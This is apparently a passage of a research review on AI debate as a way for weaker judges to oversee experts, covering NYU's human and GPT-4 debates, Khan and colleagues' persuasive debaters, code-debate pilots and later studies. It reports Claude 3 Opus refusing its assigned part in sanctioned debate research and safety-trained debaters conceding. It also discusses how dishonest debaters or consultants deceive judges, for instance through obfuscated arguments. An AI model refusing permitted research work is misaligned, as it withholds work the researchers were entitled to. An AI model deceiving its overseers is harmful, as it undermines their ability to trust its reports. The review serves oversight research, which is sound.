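To measure calibration, Michael and colleagues grouped the verdicts into bands of confidence ten percentage points wide. They compared the average confidence in each band with the share of correct verdicts, then averaged the gaps. The average gap was 0.11 for debates and 0.17 for consultancies. Part of this difference may be due to there being fewer consultancies than debates. Even perfectly calibrated judges would show some error with only a few dozen verdicts in a band, and they would show more with fewer verdicts.

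When judges were less than 90% confident, those in debates tended to be too cautious and those in consultancies too sure. Above 90%, judges were overconfident in both. Debate judges who were at least 95% sure were right 88% of the time. A judge who reports 99% confidence but is right 88% of the time scores −0.81 on average, compared with −0.53 for reporting 88%. That difference is at least as large as the points deducted for five more rounds.

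A judge's doubt is useful if the verdicts will be used to train or check an AI system, because it identifies cases that nobody should rely on. Bowman noted in his slides, *alignment workshop 2023* (2023), that the judge can decline to give a confident verdict when neither side makes a compelling case. Overconfidence near the top of the scale weakens this safeguard because people would be most inclined to trust those verdicts.

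Judges also differed in skill. The best two were right in all 36 human debates they judged, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Some of this is luck, because the average judge had only about eight human debates, and a judge with an 84% chance of being right in each debate has a one in four chance of getting all eight right. A statistical model that Michael and colleagues fitted to the verdicts suggests a narrower spread, with accuracy of about 90% for a judge one standard deviation above average and about 79% for a judge one standard deviation below.

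### Reading, thinking and waiting

In the average debate, the judge read about 3,560 characters of speeches (2.7 rounds of 1,319 characters), or roughly 600 words. The average story had 27,700 characters, nearly eight times as many. About 980 of the characters in the speeches were quoted from the story, so the judge saw 3.5% of it. Consultancy judges read slightly more, about 4,000 characters, and saw 5.8% of the story.

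Consultants quoted more of the story in each round than debaters did, but made fewer claims about it. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges give little weight to a consultant's unsupported claims, so consultants rely on evidence instead. In a debate, a claim gains weight when the opponent has had a chance to refute it and hasn't. This saves work for the judge, who doesn't have to ask one debater to prove everything if the other accepts most of it.

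Neither the paper nor NYU's archive entry for the dataset gives how long judges spent, so the figures here are estimates. Debaters took 20 to 45 minutes to read a story. At the same pace, reading the speeches in an average debate once would take 2½ to 6 minutes. If the judge spends another 2 to 5 minutes per round weighing the arguments and writing a response, the total is 8 to 19 minutes. The same assumptions give 11 to 27 minutes for a consultancy.

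These figures don't include rereading. A judge who rereads a three-round debate from the start after each break reads about 7,900 characters instead of 4,000. Waiting adds to the judge's working time only through this rereading.

On these estimates, judging a debate takes less time than reading the story, but the difference may be only a minute or two if the judge is slow and the reader is fast. Debate would save much more time on material that takes days to read, if the debates didn't grow at the same rate. Michael and colleagues find it promising that judges saw only a small share of the story. But they tested only short stories, so it isn't clear how many rounds a debate about a long technical report would need.

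Debate also shifts work from the judge to the experts. A debate needs two people who know the story, while a consultancy needs only one, although the two debaters together wrote slightly less than a single consultant did. In group discussions, NYU's judges agreed that consultancies felt considerably harder to judge because they couldn't tell whether the consultant was lying or hiding something.

### What went wrong in the mistaken sessions

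Michael and colleagues examined every human session that ended in a wrong verdict and labelled the causes. Their percentages correspond to 24 debates and 25 consultancies. One session could have several causes, and the most important were:

| Cause | Debates (of 24) | Consultancies (of 25) |
|---|---|---|
| The honest side didn't use important evidence | 11 | 5 |
| The judge missed a clear argument from the honest side | 9 | 5 |
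| The dishonest side played on a false intuition | 7 | 6 |
| The judge stopped after one round | 6 | 2 |
| The debaters didn't respond to each other | 5 | 0 |
| The judge stopped straight after changing their mind | 2 | 1 |
| The judge couldn't get key evidence from a dishonest consultant | – | 13 |

A quarter of the debates that judges got wrong ended after one round, before either debater had answered the other. One was about the opening scene of the story "The Avenger", in which a man named Robert has killed a man named Peter. The correct answer was that Robert is logical but feels emotional about the killing, and the wrong one was that cold logic has won him over completely. The honest debater quoted a line about a tear running down Robert's cheek. The dishonest debater quoted Robert calling himself a being of logic who does not understand hate, fear, joy or love. The judge said they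 wouldn't normally decide after one round, but thought there was "likely to be no follow up", and gave 70% to the wrong answer.

In the human debate about "The Cool War", a different judge also put 70% on the wrong answer after one round. This judge missed the words "small arms" in one of the honest debater's quotes and complained that the quotes didn't mention arms. The honest debater pointed out the words, and the judge apologised and asked for more. By the end of the third round, the judge was 99% sure of the correct answer. This judge scored −0.11, including the penalty for two extra rounds, while the judge of "The Avenger" scored −1.74.

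NYU paid judges by the hour, so they had no financial reason to stop early. We can't tell from these figures how much early stopping hurt accuracy, because Michael and colleagues don't report how many of the correctly judged debates also ended after one round. If a quarter of them did, stopping early made no difference. The two examples show how a reply can lead a judge to the right verdict, but the researchers chose them to illustrate a point.

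*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* proposes two remedies for mistaken verdicts: making judges wait at least one more round after the first round and after any change of mind, and rewarding correct verdicts more. The waiting rule would have affected at most eight of the 24 debates that judges got wrong. If all eight had come out right, accuracy would have risen from 84% to 90%. In the consultancies, the rule could have corrected at most three mistakes, raising accuracy from 74% to 77%. These are upper limits, since some judges would have made the same mistake a round later, and others might have been talked out of a correct answer. The rule would also add a round, with two more speeches and possibly another day, to debates that judges were already getting right.

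Extra rounds are less certain to help in the 11 debates where the honest debater overlooked useful evidence, since the judge can ask for more evidence but doesn't know what the story contains. Michael and colleagues see these mistakes as a reason for optimism, because a more skilled honest debater would avoid them. They acknowledge that dishonest debaters would improve too, and that the ones in their experiment may have missed winning strategies or given up too easily. These missed chances are hard to find in the transcripts, because someone would have to invent a better lie and guess whether the judge would have believed it.

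### Obfuscated arguments

Michael and colleagues did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in their debates, though they had stopped OpenAI's group. Of the 24 debates that judges got wrong, only one was hard for an attentive judge to follow.

OpenAI's group may still have been right about the problem. As Michael and colleagues point out, that group ran small-scale tests on tricky questions to find the limits of debate, with structured rounds, no quoted evidence and no questions from the judge. NYU's debaters wrote free text about stories and could quote from them.

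The subject probably matters most, because errors about a story are easier to locate. If Ben misrepresents why Syme accepted the mission, Ana has read the same pages and can usually quote the passage that contradicts him. In the physics debates, the honest debater knew that a step somewhere was wrong but had no such passage to quote.

Michael and colleagues recommend watching for the problem in debates on harder questions. They hope that a judge who can't follow an argument will report a probability near 50%, so that the debate fails without misleading anyone. This requires judges to be well calibrated, and theirs were not at high confidence. If Ben's argument were obfuscated but persuasive, Carla might be 95% sure it was right.

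### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. If half of the 96 consultants were dishonest, judges must have been right about 88% of the time with the honest ones to reach 74% overall. That is slightly higher than the 84% for debates, although 48 sessions are too few to tell the two apart. Debate's advantage therefore came entirely from the sessions in which the consultant argued for a wrong answer.

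Debate's advantage depends on how often consultants argue for the wrong answer. If judges behaved the same way regardless, debate would do better than consultancy only when more than about 12% of consultants argued for the wrong answer. But judges would become more trusting if fewer consultants lied, which would help the honest ones and make the remaining lies more effective.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) raises a related objection, that consultancy can be artificially weak when consultants must defend answers they would not endorse. *Confirmation bias* (2025) instead uses open consultancy, in which the expert chooses the answer to defend. Open consultancy would have made the task too easy at NYU, because consultants who had read the story and could choose their answer would have had no reason to argue for the wrong one.

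Assigning the answers makes sense if the worry is an AI system that learns to argue well for whatever earns a good rating. *Empirical Progress on Debate* describes consultancy as a stand-in for training on human ratings, where nobody is rewarded for pointing out what the system leaves out. A consultant who is wrong half the time is a severe version of this problem. The ten-point gap measures how much an opponent helps in that case, and the benefit would be smaller with an expert who is usually right.

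Later studies with human judges have found similar gaps on other subjects. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges of claims about COVID-19 were right 70.1% of the time after a debate between AI systems and 60.0% after a consultancy. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, accuracy on questions about scientific and technological discoveries barely changed after consultancy, going from 51.25% to 48.75%. These results make it less likely that NYU's finding is limited to science fiction. But the speaker in "Empirical Progress on Debate" mentions DeepMind work in which debate did not help a weaker language model judge questions without a hidden text.

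### What 250 sessions can support

The test that gave p = 0.04 treats the 250 human sessions as independent, but they were not. The same 19 people took part repeatedly, and several sessions shared a story. Consultancies also began four months after debates, by which time the group had changed.

Michael and colleagues checked whether the choice of story or question had decided the results. If it had, verdicts on the same story or question would have varied less than verdicts overall. In human debates the variance was 0.13 overall and 0.15 within a story or a question, so there is no sign of such an effect. The check is weak, though, because the average story had fewer than three human debates and the average question fewer than two.

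The researchers also fitted a mixed-effects model, which estimates the difference between debate and consultancy while allowing for variation in judges' overall skill and in how well each judge does in each kind of session. The odds of a correct verdict were about half as high in a consultancy as in a debate. For an average judge, estimated accuracy was 86% in debates and 75% in consultancies. The difference remained statistically significant (p = 0.0487).

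The model accounts for the possibility that better judges did more of the debates, but not for changes in a judge's skill over time, because it treats each judge as equally skilled in February and August. It also does not account for who was debating. Comparing the consultancies only with debates held from June onwards would better control for both timing and who was debating, but would leave fewer debates to compare.

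Both p-values are close to the usual limit of 0.05. The number of mistakes implies that judges were right in 130 of the 154 debates and 71 of the 96 consultancies. If one of those 130 verdicts had been wrong, the simple test would have given p ≈ 0.06. That could easily have happened, since the correct verdicts on "The Princess and the Physicist" and "Rx" were both shaky. The 95% interval for the difference in accuracy runs from about zero to 21 percentage points. Debate probably helped NYU's judges, but on this evidence the benefit could be anywhere from small to very large.

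The accuracy of debate itself is less uncertain, with a 95% interval of roughly 78% to 89%. This is below the 90% that OpenAI's group had wanted, although faulty questions made that standard hard to reach. Michael and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 92.5% from the debaters' ratings of the official answers, counting an answer as wrong if a debater considered it more wrong than right, and as half wrong if a debater considered both options equally defensible. Judges of human debates fell 8.5 points short of this ceiling. The true ceiling may be higher, since debaters can sometimes guess which answer the question writer had in mind even when they disagree with it.

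If judges' true accuracy were 84% in debates and 74% in consultancies, a study with 154 debates and 96 consultancies would find a significant difference only about half the time. Researchers would need about 256 sessions of each kind to find one 80% of the time. With three people in each debate and two in each consultancy, they would have to fill 1,280 places, about twice the 654 that NYU filled for its human sessions.

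## Human judges with AI debaters: which costs remain

A study with 256 debates and 256 consultancies has 1,280 roles to fill if people take all of them. If language models do the arguing, people fill only 512, because each session needs just one human judge. A model can read a story and write a speech in about a minute, at any hour. It also retains nothing from a session, so it can debate the same question again from scratch.

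Researchers still have to recruit and train judges and keep them from learning the answers. They also have the new problem of getting a model to argue well for something false.

### GPT-4 as a debater in 2023

Michael and colleagues used a version of GPT-4 that could take in 32,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) at once, enough for a whole story. The NYU participants judged 87 debates, each between two copies of GPT-4, and 76 consultancies, each with one copy.

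| | AI debate | AI consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Correct verdicts | 78% | 80% |
| Rounds per session | 3.8 | 4.2 |
| New characters quoted from the story per round | 127 | 169 |
| Share of quoted text that repeated earlier quotes | 35% | 26% |
| Information gained per round | 0.00 bits | 0.01 bits |
| Judge's average score | −1.20 | −1.16 |

The two accuracy figures don't differ significantly from each other or from those for the human sessions. The clearer difference is in the judges' workload. In an average GPT-4 debate, they read about 4,500 characters of argument, a quarter more than in a human debate, but saw only half as much of the story. Judges often said in the group meetings that they had trouble getting the model to produce new quotes. They rated it 1.6 out of 5 for responding to its opponent's arguments, compared with 2.5 for human debaters. As in the human consultancies, judges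 scored worse on average than if they had stayed at 50–50, mainly because they made confident mistakes.

GPT-4 was also poor at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when it was a dishonest consultant and 74% when it was an honest one. Among human consultants, the dishonest ones were much harder to judge. Michael and colleagues suggest that a clumsy lie is strong evidence that a consultant is dishonest, whereas a judge who finds no lie may still doubt an honest consultant. They think GPT-4's training to be helpful and honest may have made it worse at arguing dishonestly, and acknowledge that they may not have worked hard enough on its instructions.

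These sessions were easy to schedule, but a repetitive debate between two copies of GPT-4 still used up someone who could have judged a better debate on the same story.

### Thirty recruits and a thousand hours of judging

Khan, Hughes and colleagues also used QuALITY stories in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, and put more effort into their debaters. GPT-4-Turbo wrote 16 versions of each speech in the main test, and a copy of the model that hadn't seen the story picked the version most likely to persuade a judge. Every debate had three rounds, with at most 150 words per speech. Consultants had 300 words, so that judges had about the same amount to read in both conditions.

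The researchers recruited 30 judges through Pareto, a platform that finds workers by referral. They asked for fluent English and strong general reasoning, and paid $35 an hour throughout, including training. The judges went through these stages:

1. In the first week, each recruit judged 24 easy questions about articles from the magazine *Slate* and saw the correct answer after each one.
2. In the second week, they judged 24 hard questions about science fiction stories without seeing the answers. The researchers then removed everyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges, and everyone whose written explanations they rated as low in quality. This left 21 judges.
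3. The remaining judges spent one to two hours on a game from the forecasting site Metaculus that teaches people to give well-calibrated probabilities.
4. They took part in five weeks of trial experiments, then had four weeks to judge the 47 questions of the main test.

The calibration game replaced a quadratic score that many recruits misunderstood during training. They thought they could maximise it by always giving the most confident answer possible. The quadratic score rewards honest probabilities, as NYU's logarithmic score does, but a scoring rule encourages honest reports only if judges understand it.

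Khan and colleagues chose their judges by ranking them on agreement rather than on correct answers, because nobody has an answer key for the hard questions in real oversight. When they checked afterwards, ranking the judges by accuracy gave a very similar order.

Khan and colleagues also took more care than NYU to keep information from the judges. NYU showed its judges the correct answer after every session, but Khan and colleagues stopped doing so after the first week so that judges would learn less during the experiment. They decided at random for each session whether the consultant would be honest, rather than giving each judge equal numbers of honest and dishonest consultants. With equal numbers, a judge who had believed several consultants in a row would have had reason to distrust the next.

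In the main test, judges were right in 88% of debates and 78% of consultancies. In a separate experiment, judges who saw only the question and the two answers were right in 60% of 480 judgements on 24 questions. So part of the 88% comes from what a judge can guess without any argument. The 88% isn't directly comparable with NYU's 84% for human debates, because the judges, question selection and number of rounds differed.

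The quality of the debaters still limited the judges' accuracy. Khan and colleagues read every debate that ended in a wrong verdict, and in 67% of them the honest debater had chosen poor quotes. In 26%, it hadn't responded adequately to its opponent. When the researchers used weaker models as debaters, judges were less accurate than in any of the experiments with GPT-4 models.

### What the judging cost

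Khan and colleagues collected 6,476 judgements and report over a thousand hours of judging. If those hours cover all the judgements, each took at least nine minutes and cost at least $5.40 on average, for a total of at least $35,000. This excludes platform fees and the cost of running the models. The estimate for NYU was $24 to $68 per session. NYU paid less per hour but had to pay more people for each session.

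The main test produced only 953 of the judgements, or 15%. Most of the rest came from training, selection, trial experiments and follow-up experiments. Replacing the human debaters with AI made each session cheaper, but the researchers still had to prepare the judges and try out the design.

The supply of questions was another limit. After filtering out unsuitable ones and keeping only one per story, Khan and colleagues had 200 left for human judges. The seven trial experiments alone used 144 questions. A team can replace used questions by finding new stories, or reuse them by training new judges from the beginning.

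AI debaters almost eliminated waiting. In the interactive version, where judges could question the debaters, the models took 30 to 60 seconds to produce each further round. In the static version, the whole transcript was ready before the judge logged in. Judges were equally accurate in both, so researchers can use static debates and let judges work whenever they like. For static consultancies, Khan and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo question the consultant in the judge's place.

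In the written debates of 2022, Parrish and colleagues showed several judges the same human arguments, so a badly argued case could mislead all of them. Khan and colleagues avoided this by generating a new static debate for every judge, even when two judges had the same question in the same format. With human debaters, that would have meant hundreds of extra debates.

Adding up the confidence that different judges placed on each answer to a question, and choosing the answer with the higher total, raised the accuracy of debates to between 95% and 98%. Since each judge had read a different debate, it isn't clear how much of this gain came from averaging out the judges' mistakes rather than the debaters'. Six judgements at nine minutes each take about 55 minutes, which is longer than a person needs to read the story. This method of oversight would make sense only for material that takes much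 longer to read than a QuALITY story.

### Programming questions for people who cannot program

In 2024 NYU researchers tried to replace the hidden story with a real gap in understanding. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes two pilots in which people with no programming experience judged questions about code.

Judges saw a short function, an input and two possible outputs, and had to decide which output the function would produce. One function, for example, splits a text into sentences and counts those that start with the word "I". For the input "Hello world", the correct output was 0 and the wrong option was 1. Either two models debated the answer, or a single consultant defended an output chosen at random. Judges could use a search engine to look up how the programming language works.

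The researchers hired five judges through Pareto. All five had already judged debates for Khan and colleagues, so the judges needed little new instruction. In each pilot, every judge judged two debates and two consultancies, covering the same four questions.

| | First pilot | Second pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Easier (HumanEval) | Harder (APPS, "interview" level) |
| Debater and consultant | GPT-4-Turbo | Claude 3 Opus |
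| Correct verdicts in debates | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| Correct verdicts in consultancies | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Turns per debate | 5.5 | 7.6 |
| Turns per consultancy | 7.4 | 8.1 |

Across both pilots, judges were right in 16 of 20 debates and 19 of 20 consultancies. These samples are too small to show that consultancy works better than debate, since a difference at least this large would arise by chance about a third of the time. However, the researchers were using consultancy to test the experiment itself. If models understood code far better than the judges and could exploit this, dishonest consultants should have fooled the judges often, but they almost never did.

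In the first pilot, GPT-4-Turbo argued in vague terms and ignored instructions to discuss the values of particular variables. The consultant defending the answer 1 for "Hello world" claimed that the text met the function's condition in an abstract, metaphorical sense. In another session, a debater called its own answer implausible. One judge worked through the calculation alone, without needing the debaters.

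The researchers therefore chose harder questions and switched to Claude 3 Opus. It refused to take part if its instructions suggested it should mislead anyone, so they removed all such wording. It still refused or changed sides on easy questions. On hard questions it argued for wrong answers more readily, but the debaters with the correct answer also made more mistakes. To make the arguments more concrete, the researchers gave each model a step-by-step record of the program running, and had another copy of Claude alter the dishonest side's record to fit the wrong answer. This helped only slightly, and one consultant told the judge that 14 is less than 5.

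The second pilot included ten consultancies, but it also provides little evidence about dishonest consultants. Judges gave the correct answer an average probability of 65.6% with honest consultants, 87.5% with dishonest ones and 70% overall. These averages are consistent only if eight of the consultants were honest and two were dishonest. With so few sessions, assigning sides at random can leave very few dishonest consultancies, which are the cases the researchers most want to see.

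Judges made little use of the search engine, averaging fewer than three searches per session in every condition. Some searched for variable names, not realising that the programmer had made them up. The search engine was meant to give judges an outside source for checking claims, as verified quotes do in a debate about a story. Without one, a dishonest debater could invent consistent but false rules for the programming language, and a judge who can't program would have no way to notice. One reader suggested that judges should ask both debaters what to search for.

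The NYU group stopped because it couldn't find questions of the right difficulty for these models. On easy questions the models couldn't argue competently for wrong answers, and on harder ones both sides made too many errors. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* presents this as a failure of the test rather than evidence against debate, which seems right. The researchers hadn't tried fine-tuning GPT-4 or using a "helpful-only" model, one not trained against lying.

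The pilots required few resources. Trained judges were available, no human debaters had to be recruited, and 40 sessions were enough to show that the design didn't work.

### Human judges since 2024

GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus are now several generations old, so the failures of 2023 and 2024 don't show how well current models can debate. Two more recent studies focus more on what judges believe before a debate starts, which adds a requirement to recruitment.

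*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* used judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 and judges with sceptical ones. Debate improved accuracy by 15.2% for the mainstream group and by 4.7% for the sceptics. A study with only mainstream judges would have overstated how much debate helps people who start out wrong.

Carro, Mester and colleagues used 507 participants for *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). They wrote 100 pairs of true and false statements about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides over three rounds, with at most 100 words per speech. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the general topic, which helps explain their low accuracy before the debates.

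Each participant judged a single debate, so nothing they learned from one debate could affect how they judged another. Khan and colleagues instead had 21 judges, who each gave about 45 verdicts in the main test after two weeks of training and selection. That much preparation would be wasted on a single verdict, so a small trained pool suits questions about how well debate can work with good judges. The one-debate design is more suitable for studying how debate affects ordinary people.

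Carro and colleagues also tested whether what judges learned carried over to a related question on the same topic. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the increase was not statistically significant. The percentages are consistent with a group of only 89 people, and with one verdict per person, detecting a modest effect takes hundreds of recruits.

Another way to improve verdicts is to use several judges, as the UK government's AI Security Institute suggested in 2025. When Carro and colleagues combined human verdicts by weighted voting, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Voting requires more judges, but they don't have to be available at the same time. Discussion requires that too, and may not be worth the extra scheduling. In discussion panels of similar judges, those who started in a correct minority gave up their answer more often than those who started in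 a mistaken minority adopted the correct one.

Some recent work has no human judges. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), the judges are smaller or older language models. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 judges Claude Opus 4.6. One model proposes a solution to a coding or logic problem, a critic agrees or disagrees with it, and the judge decides whether the solution is correct. Adding the critic helped in three of five pairs of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them.

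Nearly all of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rebuttals made no measurable difference. If the same were true of human judges, they could read a much shorter debate. But these model judges could see the whole problem, while a judge who can't see the story may need the later rounds to learn what a debater left out. In a survey of 16 of Khan and colleagues' judges, 44% said more than three rounds would be useful. Researchers could easily test this with static debates by showing some judges only the first round.

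Model judges are much cheaper than people, but it's harder to keep them from knowing the answers. In one of Carro and colleagues' experiments, GPT-5.2 was right 84.8% of the time before reading the debates and 90.4% afterwards. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, although that drop isn't quite significant. In the COVID-19 study, model judges that imitated people with different beliefs reached 78.5% accuracy, compared with 70.1% for real people, but they may know more about COVID-19 rather than be better at judging debates. Human judges are still needed to learn how debate affects people who don't know the answer.

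### Whether people still need to debate

The best argument for dropping human debaters is that they were only ever substitutes for AI. Researchers want to know whether a person can judge a debate between AI systems, and they can now test that directly. They can also compare debaters at many levels of skill, which is difficult with people. Khan and colleagues rated 20 versions of their debaters in a tournament with model judges, and found that judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive.

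This argument depends on the dishonest model trying to win, which models with safety training often don't do. Khan and colleagues found that their debaters tended to concede when they had the wrong answer, and that small changes in wording could make this more common. Concessions make debate look better than it is because they give the judge an easy choice. Khan and colleagues therefore tuned the instructions to raise debaters' win rates on both sides, rather than judges' accuracy. Newer models still have this problem. In 2026, Carro and colleagues had to require each debater to stick to a line of argument, because models trained to be truthful might otherwise drift towards the same position.

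The main reason to keep some human debaters as a check is that people may be able to fool judges with wrong answers that a model argues badly. If they can, debates between models overstate how safe the method is. At NYU, dishonest human consultants fooled judges 40% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 13% of the time. Detecting a gap of that size takes only about 38 dishonest sessions with humans and 38 with the model, plus enough honest sessions that judges can't assume everyone is lying. A smaller gap would take more sessions to detect.

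Such a check would bring back only some of the work of running human debates. A person would still have to read the story, but they could argue against a model that answers within a minute, so no second human debater would have to be available. The person would sometimes have to argue the honest side, since judges could otherwise learn to vote against whichever debater sounded human.

People might also be useful for inventing dishonest strategies. Without any machine learning, a handful of people at OpenAI discovered that dishonest debaters could shift definitions or use obfuscated arguments. Michael and colleagues worry that if dishonest debaters start as models trained to be honest, training may never lead them to the most effective lies, and honest debaters won't learn to answer those lies. More capable systems might discover them later. Michael and colleagues recommend having people step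 in as debaters and judges during training to look for weaknesses.

The evidence that human examples make models better debaters is weak so far. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5-Turbo on 1,063 arguments by winning debaters in NYU's human debates, and it improved but still lost to Claude 2.0. They had to shorten the stories to fit the model's limits, so a current model might learn more from the same data. Michael and colleagues also doubt that people will find the strongest dishonest strategies, and think finding them may become practical only when AI systems can debate well.

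Human debaters therefore no longer seem necessary for measuring judges' accuracy, provided that the models can argue for wrong answers. Researchers can check this before spending much on judges by running a few dozen consultancies and seeing how often the dishonest ones succeed. If people can deceive judges on the same questions and the model can't, researchers need a different model or a human in the dishonest role.
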